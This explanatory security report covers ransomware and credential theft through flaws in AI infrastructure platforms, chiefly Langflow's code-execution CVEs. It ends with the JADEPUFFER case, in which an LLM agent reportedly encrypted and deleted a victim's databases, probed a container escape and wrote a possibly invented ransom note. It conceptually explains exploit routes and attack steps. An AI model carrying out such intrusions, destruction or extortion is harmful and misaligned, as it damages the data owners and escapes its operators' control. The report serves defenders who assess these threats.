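# Ransomware attacks through vulnerabilities in AI infrastructure platforms

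## AI infrastructure platforms and how ransomware works

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a computer's files so that their owner can no longer use them. The attackers then demand payment to restore the files. AI infrastructure platforms are programs that organisations use to build, host, serve and connect AI models. They include tools for designing AI workflows, servers that load a model and answer requests to it, and systems that spread computing jobs over many machines. Attackers have broken into these platforms through software flaws, and sometimes because the owner had put one on the internet without a password. Most known intrusions led to cryptocurrency mining or stolen credentials, but a few led to ransomware.

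These intrusions are fairly conventional and do not depend on tricking a model with prompts. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, treat the model as one component in a larger system of data, software and hardware. They argue that attacking that system is often more practical than a mathematical attack on the model, at least for someone who already has access. The surrounding software is also young. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, note that individuals and small teams with little security expertise often run it, frequently where untrusted networks can reach it directly. Their description of the risks as "often mundane in mechanism but severe in consequence" fits most of the cases well.

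### The layers of a deployment

No two deployments look quite alike, and a small one may put everything on a single machine, but the same few layers recur.

An orchestration platform links models, data and other services into workflows. Langflow is an open-source example. Developers build a workflow, called a flow, by dragging components into a visual editor and connecting them. One component might take in a question, for example, and another might search a product database. Other programs can run the flow through an API, the interface by which one program calls another. Developers can also write their own components in Python, so Langflow runs user-supplied code as part of its normal operation. This is one reason its flaws have been so serious.

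An AI gateway sits between an organisation's applications and the companies that sell access to models. LiteLLM, the gateway in several of the cases, supports about 140 providers, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. It stores the organisation's provider keys, which are long secret strings that work like passwords and charge usage to the organisation's account. Applications and staff get virtual keys instead, each with its own budget and limits. A master key gives full administrative access to anyone who holds it, so LiteLLM's *Quickstart* tells operators to treat it like a root password.

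Organisations that run models themselves need an inference server, which loads a model into memory and answers requests to it. One such server, Ollama, keeps its model files in an ordinary directory on disk, and on Linux its service account needs read and write access to that directory. An intruder who controls the account could encrypt the models without further privileges. By default, Ollama accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the network. Another inference server, vLLM, has a built-in key that protects only some of its functions, and vLLM's *Security* tells operators not to rely on that key alone.

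A vector database finds the documents relevant to a question. Software first turns each passage of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. LlamaIndex's *Qdrant* describes a connector that stores embeddings and documents together in the vector database Qdrant, so deleting the index may also delete the text. A self-hosted copy of Qdrant has no password or encryption by default. Qdrant warns that anyone with network access to such a copy can read, write or delete all of its data.

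Object storage, such as Amazon's S3, holds the large files, including source documents, training data, checkpoints (saved states of a model in training) and often backups. Programs access it with a cloud credential, and a credential with broad permissions may give access to much more of the cloud account than one folder.

The last layer is the compute cluster, a group of machines that share heavy jobs such as training. Ray is open-source software that divides the work among them. Its developers say Ray "faithfully executes code that is passed to it", and they leave network isolation to the operator. Until late 2025, the open-source version did not enforce a login on its dashboard or API. Saglam (2025) acknowledged in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that anyone who could reach the dashboard over the network could interact with the cluster.

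### One request and the credentials behind it

Suppose an employee asks a company chatbot how much parental leave she has left. The chatbot passes her question to a flow on a Langflow server, which turns it into an embedding and sends it to the Qdrant database, with a key if one is set. Qdrant returns the few passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The flow may then use a cloud credential to fetch the full policy from object storage, and a username and password to look up her record in the personnel database. It combines all this into one prompt and sends it to LiteLLM with a virtual key. LiteLLM checks the virtual key against its own database, attaches the real provider key and forwards the prompt to the provider, or forwards the prompt to an Ollama server inside the company. The answer returns along the same path. Separately, Ray might run an overnight job that reprocesses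 the policies and rebuilds the index, which requires access to object storage and Qdrant.

Nearly every hop needs a credential, and the employee supplies none of them, so the servers must already have them. Langflow encrypts saved credentials and keeps them in its database. Langflow's *Global variables* explains that it can also import them from the server's environment, the named values that an operating system gives a program at startup. The encryption helps if a thief gets only a copy of the database, but much less if an intruder is on the running server, because Langflow must be able to decrypt the credentials to use them. EnterpriseDB, a database company that offers Langflow as part of its product, warns customers that a single key encrypts every user's stored values, with no isolation between users.

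The gateway is an even more valuable target. The sample configuration that LiteLLM publishes for new users puts three secrets in the gateway's environment: the master key, the key that encrypts stored provider keys, and the database connection string, which includes the database's address, username and password. The security firm Socket, cited in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), says a LiteLLM installation may also run alongside cloud identities.

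Microsoft (2026) investigated an intrusion in which attackers read a LiteLLM gateway's environment, found the connection string, logged in to the database behind the gateway and copied its records of models and virtual keys. The intrusion ended in theft and cryptomining. Operators can reduce what a server exposes by limiting what each credential opens or keeping secrets in a separate store. But a process must be able to obtain any secret it needs, and code running inside that process can usually obtain it too.

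### Flaws, scores and containers

Remote code execution means running code inside such a process from elsewhere on the network. Some flaws allow this only for users with an account, so attackers look for a second flaw to get past the login. Microsoft describes such a pair for LiteLLM. CVE-2026-42271 lets a logged-in user run commands on the gateway. CVE-2026-48710, a flaw in a web component called Starlette, can remove the need to log in. In configurations where it does, an attacker can combine the two flaws to run code without an account.

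Those labels are CVE numbers, public identifiers that each stand for one known vulnerability and consist of a year and a serial number. Vendors, scanners and newspapers can all use the same number for the same flaw. An entry normally lists the affected versions, but Yang and colleagues point out that many AI projects use build numbers or a moving "latest" label instead of ordinary version numbers, so a scanner may misjudge whether a server is vulnerable.

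Most vulnerabilities also get a severity score from 0 to 10, with scores from 7 rated high and from 9 critical. The score can be a poor measure of the risk to a particular server, as two LiteLLM flaws reported by TechRadar show. One, rated 8.7, lets users with minimal privileges reach administrative functions and from there run malware. The other, rated 5.3 (medium), lets a user send the gateway's requests, which carry the provider keys, to a server the attacker chooses. For an organisation mainly worried about its provider accounts, the medium flaw may be nearly as bad.

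A score also doesn't show whether anyone has exploited a vulnerability. Defenders can check this in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for an entry: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy such as an update. The list is deliberately short. CISA's guidance on *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the catalog, reports that attackers had ever used less than 4% of known vulnerabilities. Of those, they were using 42% on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days. These figures cover software in general, not AI platforms specifically. The catalog also does not cover every danger. A server that its owner opened to the internet without a password may contain no flaw that could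 receive a CVE number or a catalog entry.

Much of this software runs in containers, which isolate applications that share a host machine. In principle, an intruder inside one container cannot touch the rest. Operators sometimes undo that isolation for convenience by giving a container access to the Docker socket, Docker's control channel. A process that can write to the socket can in effect control the host. In one of Microsoft's cases, intruders in Kestra, an orchestration platform, used the socket to read the environments of neighbouring containers, which tend to hold cloud keys and database passwords.

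### How a ransomware attack proceeds

A ransomware attack begins when intruders gain access through a vulnerability, a stolen password or a tampered software package. They collect any passwords, keys and tokens they find on the machine (credential harvesting) and use them to reach other machines (lateral movement). They look for the data the organisation needs most, and capable attackers also look for its backups. They then run the program that encrypts files and leave a ransom note. The order varies, and attackers skip steps. On an AI gateway or orchestration platform, the steps between access and encryption can be very short, because the credentials are already on the first machine and a connection string gives direct access to a database.

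Ransomware nearly always combines two kinds of cipher. A symmetric cipher uses the same key to lock and unlock data. It is fast enough that an ordinary processor can encrypt a gigabyte or more per second, so a 40-gigabyte model file takes about a minute. But if the attackers used only this cipher, the key would have to be on the victim's machine at some point, and an analyst who recovered it could unlock everything. A public-key cipher locks data with a public key and unlocks it with a private one. It is slow, and the common RSA cipher with a 2,048-bit key can lock only about 245 bytes at a time, which is far too little for a model file but enough for a symmetric key.

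So the malware carries the attackers' public key and proceeds roughly as follows. For a file F it generates a random symmetric key K, typically 256 bits long, and a nonce n, a number that the cipher needs for each encryption and that need not be secret. It then computes

C = Encrypt(K, n, F)

W = Lock(public key, K)

and writes C over the original file, stores W and n beside it, and erases K from memory. To get F back, someone needs K and n, and to get K from W someone needs the private key, which never left the attackers' hands. The victim has C, W, n and usually the public key as well, and none of it helps. Guessing K means searching 2^256 possibilities, about 10^77. Deriving the private key from an RSA public key means factoring a number of more than 600 digits, for which nobody has published a practical method. Victims do sometimes escape because the malware's programmers made a mistake,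 such as a predictable random number, or because a defender copied K out of memory while the program was still running. If the programmers did their work properly, what remains is a backup or the attackers' cooperation.

If the malware instead fails to store W or n, the victim is worse off, because even the attackers cannot restore the file. Attackers who simply delete a database and leave a ransom demand cannot restore the data either. These attacks may at first look just like ransomware to the victim, but they destroy the data, and paying will not recover it.

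CISA's *#StopRansomware Guide* describes how ransomware demands have changed. In single extortion, attackers demand money for decryption, and a victim with good backups can refuse. In double extortion, they also copy the data before encrypting it and threaten to publish it, which backups cannot prevent. Some groups now skip the encryption and rely only on the threat to publish.

### Three questions for every case

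News about AI platforms and ransomware often combines claims that need separate evidence, so it helps to ask the same three questions about each case.

To establish that attackers got in through an AI platform, investigators need logs, or at least a sequence of events that starts in the platform's own process. Finding ransomware on a machine that also runs Ollama does not establish that the attackers came through Ollama.

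A researcher may find an encryption program on an attacker's server, or a criminal group may announce that it will use stolen credentials for extortion. Such findings are evidence of capability or intent, but they don't show that the attackers ran ransomware or encrypted anyone's files.

One question is whether a real organisation lost data. Security companies set up decoys, also called honeypots, which are systems built for attackers to break into while the owner records what they do. An attack on a decoy can be genuine and include a ransom note, yet have no victim. Where there is a victim, it matters whether the data was made unreadable, deleted or copied, because a company whose keys were stolen has a different problem from one that can no longer open its models. Much of the evidence comes from security vendors, which see mainly their own customers and decoys and also sell protection against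 the attacks they describe. Their findings should not be dismissed for that reason, but a vendor's "yes" to one of these questions should not be taken as a "yes" to the other two.

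## Code-execution flaws in Langflow

Most of the evidence linking AI platforms to ransomware starts with a Langflow server. The server runs Python written by its users, which Sunkavally (2025), a researcher at the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, called "remote code execution as a feature" in *Unsafe at Any Speed*. Sunkavally also noted that Langflow deliberately had no sandbox to keep that code from reaching the rest of the server.

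An intruder with a stolen Langflow account can run programs on the server. In most web applications, the intruder could read or change whatever the account can see, but would need a further bug to run programs. Langflow's login is therefore the main barrier between a stranger and the server's provider keys and database passwords, and an attacker can get in through any function that the developers forget to put behind it.

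This also makes some Langflow vulnerability reports hard to interpret. Sunkavally found four earlier critical CVEs questionable because they seemed to assume that the owner had turned off the login or that the attacker already had an account, and in either case the attacker could run code anyway. Sunkavally wanted to know what someone without an account could do to a server with the login turned on.

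### How CVE-2025-3248 worked

Langflow had an endpoint (an address where a server accepts a particular kind of request) that took Python code and reported whether it was valid.

The server first parsed the text into a structured outline of the program, which is safe because parsing doesn't run any code. It then picked out the import statements and function definitions. It tested the imports by loading the Python modules they named, and the function definitions by compiling them and passing them to exec, Python's built-in command for running code.

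This is less reckless than it sounds, because Python doesn't run a function's body when it executes the definition. It stores the body under a name, and the body runs only when other code calls the function. Sunkavally's first attempts to get around this failed. The import test would load an attacker's module only if the attacker had already put a file on the server, and overwriting the names of existing functions achieved nothing.

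But Python evaluates some parts of a function's definition immediately, even if nobody ever calls the function. One such part is a default value, such as the number of results a search function returns unless the caller asks for a different number. The programmer can write a calculation there, and Python works it out when it reads the definition. Python does the same with decorators, which are labels above a function that change how it behaves. Both can contain any expression, including one that starts a program on the machine, so an attacker who put an instruction in either place could get the server to run it during the check. Sunkavally found the route through decorators, and another researcher later published the one through default values.

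The second mistake was that the endpoint required no login. Together, the two mistakes let anyone who could reach the server take it over, and the flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. Either mistake alone would have done limited harm, because strangers could do little with an endpoint that only parsed code, and running code would have given logged-in users little that they didn't already have. Sunkavally showed that the server's reply could include its environment variables, among them the Langflow administrator's username and password.

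Version 1.3.0 added the missing login check but kept the call to exec. According to Trend Micro's *Critical Langflow Vulnerability (CVE-2025-3248) Actively Exploited to Deliver Flodrix Botnet*, the server now checks for a valid session token or API key, and then for an active account, before running any of the endpoint's code. Sunkavally pointed out that an ordinary user could still exploit the exec call to gain administrator privileges, but did not think this mattered much, because ordinary users could run code by design.

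According to Sunkavally's timeline, Horizon3.ai reported the flaw on 22 February 2025 and spent some days seeking a response, first through GitHub and then through DataStax, one of Langflow's corporate backers. The developers merged a fix on 5 March but did not release it until 31 March. Because Langflow is open source, anyone could have read the fix in the project's code during those nearly four weeks. The CVE became public on 7 April, and two days later a third party published a working exploit.

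CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report* (2025) describes several groups exploiting the flaw that same April. CISA added it to the KEV catalog on 5 May and gave US federal agencies until 26 May to deal with it. The number of possible victims was fairly small, at least at first. Langflow had more than 50,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity among developers, but Sunkavally cited a count of just over 500 servers open to the internet. That count, from the connected-device search engine Censys, would have missed servers reachable only from a company's own network.

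### The later flaws

The 1.3.0 fix required a login for one route to exec, but CVE-2026-33017 was another. Langflow lets the owner of a flow make it public so that visitors can use it without an account, and the endpoint that builds public flows therefore deliberately requires no login. However, the endpoint mistakenly let visitors supply their own flow definition containing Python code, which the server ran instead of the stored definition. Requiring a login would have broken the feature, so the server needed to ignore the visitor's definition and use its own copy.

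The cloud security company Sysdig recorded attacks on CVE-2026-33017 within about 20 hours of its disclosure in March 2026, faster than most organisations update an internal tool. A social media post collected in Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025) describes the two flaws as "same sink, diff endpoint". A sink is the place in a program where untrusted input reaches a dangerous operation. The post advises reviewers to search the code for the dangerous call instead of looking up CVE numbers. That seems right for Langflow, because a server fully patched against the first flaw could still be open to the second.

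Two further CVEs concern the original code-checking endpoint. Resecurity, a security company, traces CVE-2026-0770 to the same exec call and the same evaluation of decorators and default values. The flaw affects Langflow versions through 1.7.3. Attackers have exploited it since at least June 2026, and CISA added it to the KEV catalog on 21 July.

CVE-2026-0768 took longer to attract attention. According to SecurityWeek, a researcher submitted it in July 2025 through the Zero Day Initiative, which buys and discloses vulnerabilities. It became public in January 2026 as a zero-day, meaning no fix was available. GCVE (2026), a public vulnerability database, dates the disclosure to 9 January and the first known exploitation to 29 August, more than seven months later. The official description in *CVE-2026-0768* (2026), published by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, says the attacker's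 code runs as root, the account with full control of the system.

Both CVEs are described as exploitable without authentication, although version 1.3.0 had put a login on that endpoint in March 2025. One possible explanation is a Langflow setting that logs every visitor in automatically, so that a login check stops nobody. If so, the two CVEs would resemble the older ones that Sunkavally found questionable, but servers with that setting would still be vulnerable. INCIBE's description neither confirms nor rules out this explanation.

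It is also unclear which versions CVE-2026-0768 affects. SecurityWeek lists every release up to 1.4.2, while GCVE lists only 1.4.2, which may be just the version the researcher tested. Holm Security's *Cybercriminals are hijacking Langflow servers for cloud keys* reports that Langflow tightened its code validation on 1 September 2026, in versions 1.11.6 and 1.12.0, without confirming that this closed the flaw. Holm Security, which sells vulnerability scanning, recommends treating the upgrade as necessary but unverified. Version 1.12.0 also has an optional sandbox, which addresses the part of the problem that the 2025 fix did not address.

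CVE-2025-34291 has a different root cause, and the attack starts in the browser of someone who is logged in to Langflow. When the victim visits a malicious web page, a script on the page sends a request to their Langflow server, and the browser attaches their session cookie. A server should refuse to share its reply with an unrelated website, but Langflow's settings allowed it, and the reply contained a fresh login token. The attacker could then use the victim's account to run code through Langflow, even if the endpoint that runs the code was working as intended. In principle, the attack can also reach a server that is not on the public internet, provided the victim's browser can reach it.

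CVE-2026-5027 is a path-traversal flaw, a very old kind of bug that has nothing to do with AI or with exec. Langflow did not properly check the names of uploaded files, so a crafted name could make the server save a file outside the upload folder. An attacker who can choose where a file goes may be able to put it somewhere the system will later run it.

CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-0768, CVE-2026-0770 and CVE-2026-33017 share a root cause. In each case, Langflow ran Python code from unauthenticated users. The browser and upload flaws had different causes, though the missing sandbox made the browser flaw much worse. The news site Forkast reported in September 2026 that attackers had exploited only one known Langflow vulnerability before 2026 and had since targeted 11 more.

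### What attackers installed

Ransomware is a small part of what researchers have seen on these servers. In April 2025, CrowdStrike observed intruders installing XMRig, a program that mines cryptocurrency, and VShell, a tool for controlling a machine remotely. The intruders also copied the system's password files and looked for cloud credentials. They set up scheduled tasks and changed remote-login settings so that they could return. Updating Langflow would not have removed the programs or reversed these changes.

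Two campaigns added Langflow servers to botnets, which are groups of hijacked machines that an operator can direct to flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. Trend Micro described the first, Flodrix, in June 2025. The attackers listed Langflow servers open to the internet and broke in with an exploit that someone else had published. They collected information about each server, including its environment, then downloaded Flodrix, a descendant of the older botnet program LeetHozer, in versions for several kinds of processor.

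In the case Trend Micro studied, the attackers' script started Flodrix with an invalid setting, and the program contacted its control server, shut down and deleted itself. Trend Micro interprets this as a test of which version would run on the machine, and thinks the attackers were probably profiling servers to find valuable targets for later. That is plausible, but a mistake in the script would have produced much the same behaviour. Trend Micro warned that victims could lose sensitive data, but did not document a theft from a named organisation. CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2025), a government alert published two days later, repeats the findings of "security researchers", so it should not count as separate confirmation.

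The second botnet came more than a year after the fix. *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) describes attackers using CVE-2025-3248 to deliver a customised version of Gafgyt, a long-established botnet program. This version used an unusual cipher to hide its communications, and its only function was to flood targets, which it could do in four ways. It had no miner and could not survive a restart or spread to other machines. Cashdollar, a researcher at the internet infrastructure company Akamai, suggests that AI servers are attractive for such attacks because they tend to have a lot of bandwidth and few restrictions on outgoing traffic.

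Cashdollar doesn't say how many servers were infected, and the request printed in the article may not have worked. Its command is in an ordinary statement. According to Sunkavally, the code-checking endpoint ran only imports and function definitions, so it would have parsed that statement without running it. Cashdollar may have simplified the request for publication, or some of the attackers' requests may have failed.

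By the second half of 2026, much of the reported activity was key theft. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities and runs decoy servers, saw attackers use CVE-2026-0768 to look for environment variables, secret keys and remote-login access. Their targets included the file that holds the key to Langflow's saved credentials. SecurityWeek reported over 360 attempts on VulnCheck's decoys in the UK by the end of August, about two days after the first known exploitation. Forkast contrasts this quiet collection of credentials with ransomware and other destructive attacks.

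In November 2026, according to posts on Intruder's page, an attacker broke into one of VulnCheck's decoys through CVE-2025-3248, targeted the stored AI and cloud keys, and found a way to decrypt them. The attacker used an IP address that Microsoft had linked to an AI agent that hunts for leaked secrets. No real organisation lost keys, but the attack confirms that an intruder on the server can decrypt the keys stored there.

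The internet-monitoring company GreyNoise reported 3,968 connection attempts for CVE-2025-3248 and 4,770 for CVE-2026-0770 in one week of September 2026, and described them as part of ordinary mass scanning. These figures don't measure how many servers attackers compromised, because a single scanner can make thousands of attempts and most of them may reach machines that don't run Langflow.

### CrowdStrike's statement about ransomware

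In the announcement of its *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), CrowdStrike wrote that in 2025 adversaries "exploited vulnerabilities in AI development platforms to establish persistence and deploy ransomware". The announcement did not name a platform, a type of ransomware or a victim.

The full report supplies two of the three missing details. In a passage on threats to AI systems, CrowdStrike names Langflow and CVE-2025-3248. According to an accompanying diagram, the operators of Cerber, a ransomware family that first appeared in 2016, used the flaw to deploy ransomware and distribute "hundreds of ransom notes". Langflow is the only platform that the passage connects with ransomware, although the announcement referred to platforms in the plural. CrowdStrike does not identify a victim or give a country, industry, ransom amount or number of organisations affected.

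Hundreds of ransom notes could come from a single server, because ransomware commonly leaves a copy of its note in every folder it encrypts. Hundreds of separate victims are also unlikely, at least in the early months. By Sunkavally's figure, roughly 500 Langflow servers were exposed to the public internet in April 2025, and the attackers would have had to encrypt a large share of them. The announcement mentions "more than 90 organizations" just before the sentence about ransomware, but that number belongs to a different incident, in which tampered software packages used AI tools on victims' own machines to look for credentials and cryptocurrency.

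CrowdStrike had already published most of this in August 2025. Its *2025 Threat Hunting Report* lists Cerber, XMRig and VShell among the malware that attackers installed through Langflow that April. The 2026 report describes the same flaw and ransomware, and its account also starts in April 2025. It probably repeats the earlier observation, with the ransom notes as the main new detail, so the two reports are best treated as one piece of evidence.

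CrowdStrike is well placed to know that Cerber arrived through Langflow, because its software runs on customers' machines and can track which process started which program. However, it has not published the logs or specified whether the affected machines belonged to customers. A real victim is quite likely, since CrowdStrike's analysts hunt for intruders in customers' systems, but they also use decoys. The 2026 report describes one that they built to watch thieves use stolen credentials. At most, the published account shows that Cerber's operators probably used a Langflow flaw to deploy ransomware in 2025. It is not known whether any organisation lost files that it needed.

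CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report*, which covers July 2025 to June 2026, describes in its introduction how attackers exploit AI-related server software to mine cryptocurrency and collect sensitive configuration data. The introduction does not mention ransomware on AI platforms.

### CISA's ransomware marking

The other evidence people cite is a field in the KEV catalog. CISA (2023) added a column headed "Known to be Used in Ransomware Campaigns" to help organisations decide which flaws to fix first. Each entry is either "Known" or "Unknown". CISA can change an entry at any time and doesn't announce changes, so anyone tracking them has to compare copies of the catalog.

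GreyNoise did this for every day of 2025 and found 59 vulnerabilities that had changed from "Unknown" to "Known", between one and 1,353 days after CISA listed them. CVE-2025-3248 was not among them. Its entry changed to "Known" between 9 June and 20 August 2026. Thrunt's *Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability*, a copy of the entry from 9 June, still had "Unknown", and PremierePC's copy, published under the same title, had "Known" by 20 August. The copy in GCVE's database had "Unknown" on 24 July, but it may have come from an older snapshot, so it doesn't reliably narrow the range.

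"Known" means that CISA has concluded that ransomware campaigns use the flaw. This deserves some weight because CISA receives reports from victims who never go public. But the field does not include the name of the ransomware, the dates of attacks or the number of victims, and CISA did not publish its reasons for this change. It may have had its own evidence or relied on a security company's public report. If it relied on a public report, citing both that report and the marking counts the same evidence twice. The marking applies to a single CVE, so it cannot show that ransomware groups have used any of Langflow's other flaws.

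"Unknown" is weaker still, because it does not mean that CISA looked for ransomware and found none. The Langflow entry stayed at "Unknown" for at least ten months after CrowdStrike publicly named Cerber. Either CISA considered that account insufficient or nobody had updated the field. The entry changed around the time of Sysdig's July 2026 report on JADEPUFFER, a database extortion operation that began with the same flaw. That report is the most likely reason, though CISA has not confirmed it.

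## Database extortion launched from a Langflow server

In late June 2026, attackers broke into a Langflow server through CVE-2025-3248, the code-checking flaw that the developers had fixed fifteen months earlier. From there they connected to a separate database server, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted whole databases and left a ransom note. Sysdig named the operator JADEPUFFER in its account, published on 1 July. In *JADEPUFFER*, Clark (2026) calls the attack the first documented case of agentic ransomware, meaning that a large language model (LLM) carried out the extortion from beginning to end.

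Clark, who directs threat research at Sysdig, published far more detail about this attack than CrowdStrike did about Cerber, including parts of the attackers' code and some exact times. Most press coverage was about the language model. For organisations that run Langflow, it matters more whether the Langflow flaw gave the attackers access to the database, and the evidence that it did is much weaker.

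### What the attackers took from the Langflow host

The attackers sent Python programs to Langflow's code-checking endpoint, and the server ran them. The first programs identified the machine, its network connections and what else was running on it. The next ones searched for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Gemini keys, database passwords, and cryptocurrency wallets with their recovery phrases. They also searched for cloud credentials, both from the big American providers and specifically from Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

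The attackers then copied the PostgreSQL database behind Langflow, which held saved credentials, API keys and user records. They wrote the data to local files, read the files and then deleted them. Clark does not report whether the attackers decrypted the saved credentials.

They also scanned the internal network for databases, file stores and stores of secrets, and tried default passwords on them. One password worked on MinIO, an object store that organisations can host themselves, with the same interface as Amazon's S3. The store held application data, backups, machine-learning files and the state files of Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud infrastructure. The attackers picked out two files whose names suggested credentials, and one contained an access key and its secret. They could apparently have damaged the backups and machine-learning files at this point, but Clark describes them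 only listing and reading files.

Finally, they added a scheduled task that contacted their own server every 30 minutes. The published version of the task ignored any reply, so it could show the attackers that the machine was still running but could not let them back in after a Langflow update.

### What they destroyed on the database server

According to Clark, the attackers' real target was a production server running MySQL, a widely used database, and Nacos, a program from Alibaba. Both programs were reachable from the internet. Nacos stores settings for systems built from many small services and helps those services find one another. Without its settings, a service may not start properly even if its data is intact.

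The AI agent that Clark thinks carried out the attack logged in to MySQL as root, the account with full control of the database. It then tried several ways to become an administrator of Nacos.

One method the agent tried was forging a Nacos login token. Nacos signs its tokens with a secret key, so anyone who knows the key can make a valid token. Many Nacos installations still use a default key that has been public since 2020. The agent gave up on forgery after an error message showed that this server's owner had set a different key.

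The agent also tried CVE-2021-29441, a flaw that lets an outsider skip the Nacos login. Clark does not say whether this worked. One of the databases the agent later listed for deletion was called nacos-2.3.2. If the server was running that version of Nacos, the attempt probably failed, because the developers had fixed the flaw in version 1.4.1.

A much simpler method worked. Nacos kept its user accounts in the MySQL database, so the agent used its root access to add an administrator account there.

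Clark nevertheless blames the 2021 flaw and "an unchanged default signing key" in the conclusions, and Muncaster (2026) repeats this in *Researchers Claim First Fully Agentic Ransomware*. Blaming the key contradicts Clark's description of the attack. Updating Nacos and changing its key are sensible precautions, but they would not have stopped someone with the root password. The attackers did not need a Nacos administrator account to encrypt its settings, because the settings were in MySQL too.

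For about eight minutes, the agent tested whether it could use MySQL's file functions to escape the database's container. Among other things, it looked for the Docker socket. Clark does not describe a successful escape.

The agent then encrypted the settings with MySQL's built-in encryption function, so it did not need a separate ransomware program. It saved an encrypted copy of the 1,342 items in a new table and deleted the original table and the one that held earlier versions. It left a ransom note in another table, with the demand, a Bitcoin address and an email address. Two minutes later, it replaced the note's text with a version that gave the exact number of items.

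The agent also deleted data, first row by row and then whole databases at a time. The names on its list suggest that the data included customer records, user accounts and a points scheme. One deletion failed because tables in another database depended on the data, so the agent switched off the check that protects such links, repeated the deletion and switched the check back on.

According to the ransom note, the attackers had encrypted customer data, personal information and the Nacos settings, but the published code encrypts only the settings. If the agent deleted the customer data without encrypting it, as the code suggests, no decryption key could restore it.

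### Whether the Langflow flaw opened the database

The flaw let the attackers run programs on the Langflow host, and those programs connected to the database server. To log in to MySQL, the attackers also needed the root password. Sysdig did not see them find it on the Langflow host, and Clark describes its origin as unknown.

Clark is less careful in the conclusion, describing an agent that "harvested and reused credentials". Readers could easily take this to mean that the database password came from Langflow. The agent did collect credentials there, but no published evidence shows that any of them worked on the database server.

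Five days later, CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* reported that the root password had not come from the victim's environment, which indicated that a person had obtained it in an earlier compromise. HSToday's *The ‘First’ AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin*, an extract from TechCrunch, states more firmly that someone obtained the credentials separately and gave them to the operation. Silicon Canals says the credentials "got the agent through the door", although the agent had entered Langflow through a software flaw.

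The password plausibly came from an earlier compromise, but it could also have been weak enough to guess, or someone could have bought it. Sysdig has not published evidence showing which explanation is correct.

The database server was also open to the internet, so anyone with the root password could probably have connected to it from a rented machine, without going through Langflow. The attacker does not seem to have needed the Langflow server, though using somebody else's server helps hide where an attack comes from and may have been convenient for other reasons.

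Updating Langflow would have protected its host and denied the attackers this starting point. To protect the database, its owner needed to replace the root password and block outside connections. The case is therefore good evidence that attackers have used a Langflow flaw in an extortion operation, but it does little to show that the flaw caused the data loss.

### Whether payment could have restored the settings

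The agent generated one random key, used it to encrypt all 1,342 items and printed it on the screen. It did not encrypt the key with the attackers' public key, as ordinary ransomware does. Clark writes that the agent never stored the key or sent it anywhere, and concludes that the victim could not recover the settings even by paying.

Guessing the key would be hopeless. The agent made it by joining two random identifiers, each with 122 random bits, for a total of 244. The ransom note mentioned AES-256, which uses a 256-bit key, but MySQL uses a 128-bit key by default. That still leaves up to 2^128 possible keys, or about 3 × 10^38.

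A copy of the key may have survived. The agent evidently received output from its programs, because it reacted to their error messages. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026), a follow-up about the same operator's return, describes a program that sends information back through Langflow's error messages. If the printed key reached the agent in a similar way, it may still be in the agent's record of the session, whether or not the operator ever noticed it. Otherwise, it may have ended up in the Langflow server's log, where programs running on a server often leave their printed output.

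Sysdig might have a copy of the encryption key. Clark writes that the attackers' terminal displayed the full access key stolen from MinIO, so Sysdig seems to have recorded at least some of what the programs printed. Clark does not say whether those recordings include the encryption key.

The key may also be recorded on the database server, because the agent included it in the command it sent to MySQL. MySQL can log every command, and this log would normally have contained the key, but it is off by default. The binary log, which administrators use to copy or restore a database, records the changed rows by default instead of the command, so it would contain the encrypted settings without the key. A monitoring product could also have saved the command, as could a recording of the network traffic if the connection was unencrypted.

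Clark's advice to expect nothing from paying is still sound, because a victim had no reason to think the attackers had kept the key, and the key would have restored only the Nacos settings. But "unrecoverable" is too strong unless someone checked these places, and Clark does not mention anyone doing so.

### The claim of copied data and the Bitcoin address

The deletion code contained a comment that the databases were "already backed up" to a server at a particular internet address. Such a copy would have made double extortion possible. Sysdig found no evidence of one, and the address appeared nowhere else in the data it captured, so Clark treats the comment as the agent's unverified claim. In the follow-up, Clark writes that there was no evidence in either operation of stolen data leaving the victim's systems.

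Clark's remarks to CyberScoop seem to conflict with this, because Clark referred to "the staging server used for the stolen data". Clark may have meant only that the server was intended for that use.

The agent may have written the comment because the operator told it that a copy existed, or the model may have made the claim up. A real copy may also have existed without Sysdig being able to see it, because whoever already had the root password could have downloaded the databases earlier by another route. The owner would have to treat the data as possibly stolen.

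The Bitcoin address is also odd because it is a standard example from Bitcoin's developer documentation, where it illustrates one type of address. It would have appeared many times in a language model's training data, so a model could have reproduced it when generating the note.

The Bitcoin address also belongs to a working wallet. Clark found 737 transactions and about 46 bitcoin received over the wallet's history, with every deposit quickly moved elsewhere. Either the operator controls the wallet, or the model invented the address and a victim who paid would have sent money to an unrelated person who collects stray deposits. Sysdig could not see the agent's instructions and does not choose between these explanations.

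The email address looks more genuine. The operator probably controls it, because the ransomware they brought on the return visit contained the same address. Clark had at first counted it among the details the model might have made up, since it appeared in no threat database or victim report.

### How much the language model did

Clark offers four lines of evidence that a language model ran the attack, and they are not equally good.

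The attackers' programs were full of comments explaining what each step was for and why some databases were better targets than others. People rarely annotate code that they will run once and throw away, but language models routinely do, so the comments are strong evidence that a model wrote the programs. The comments alone do not show that the model decided when to run them, because a person could have copied the programs from a chatbot one at a time and run them.

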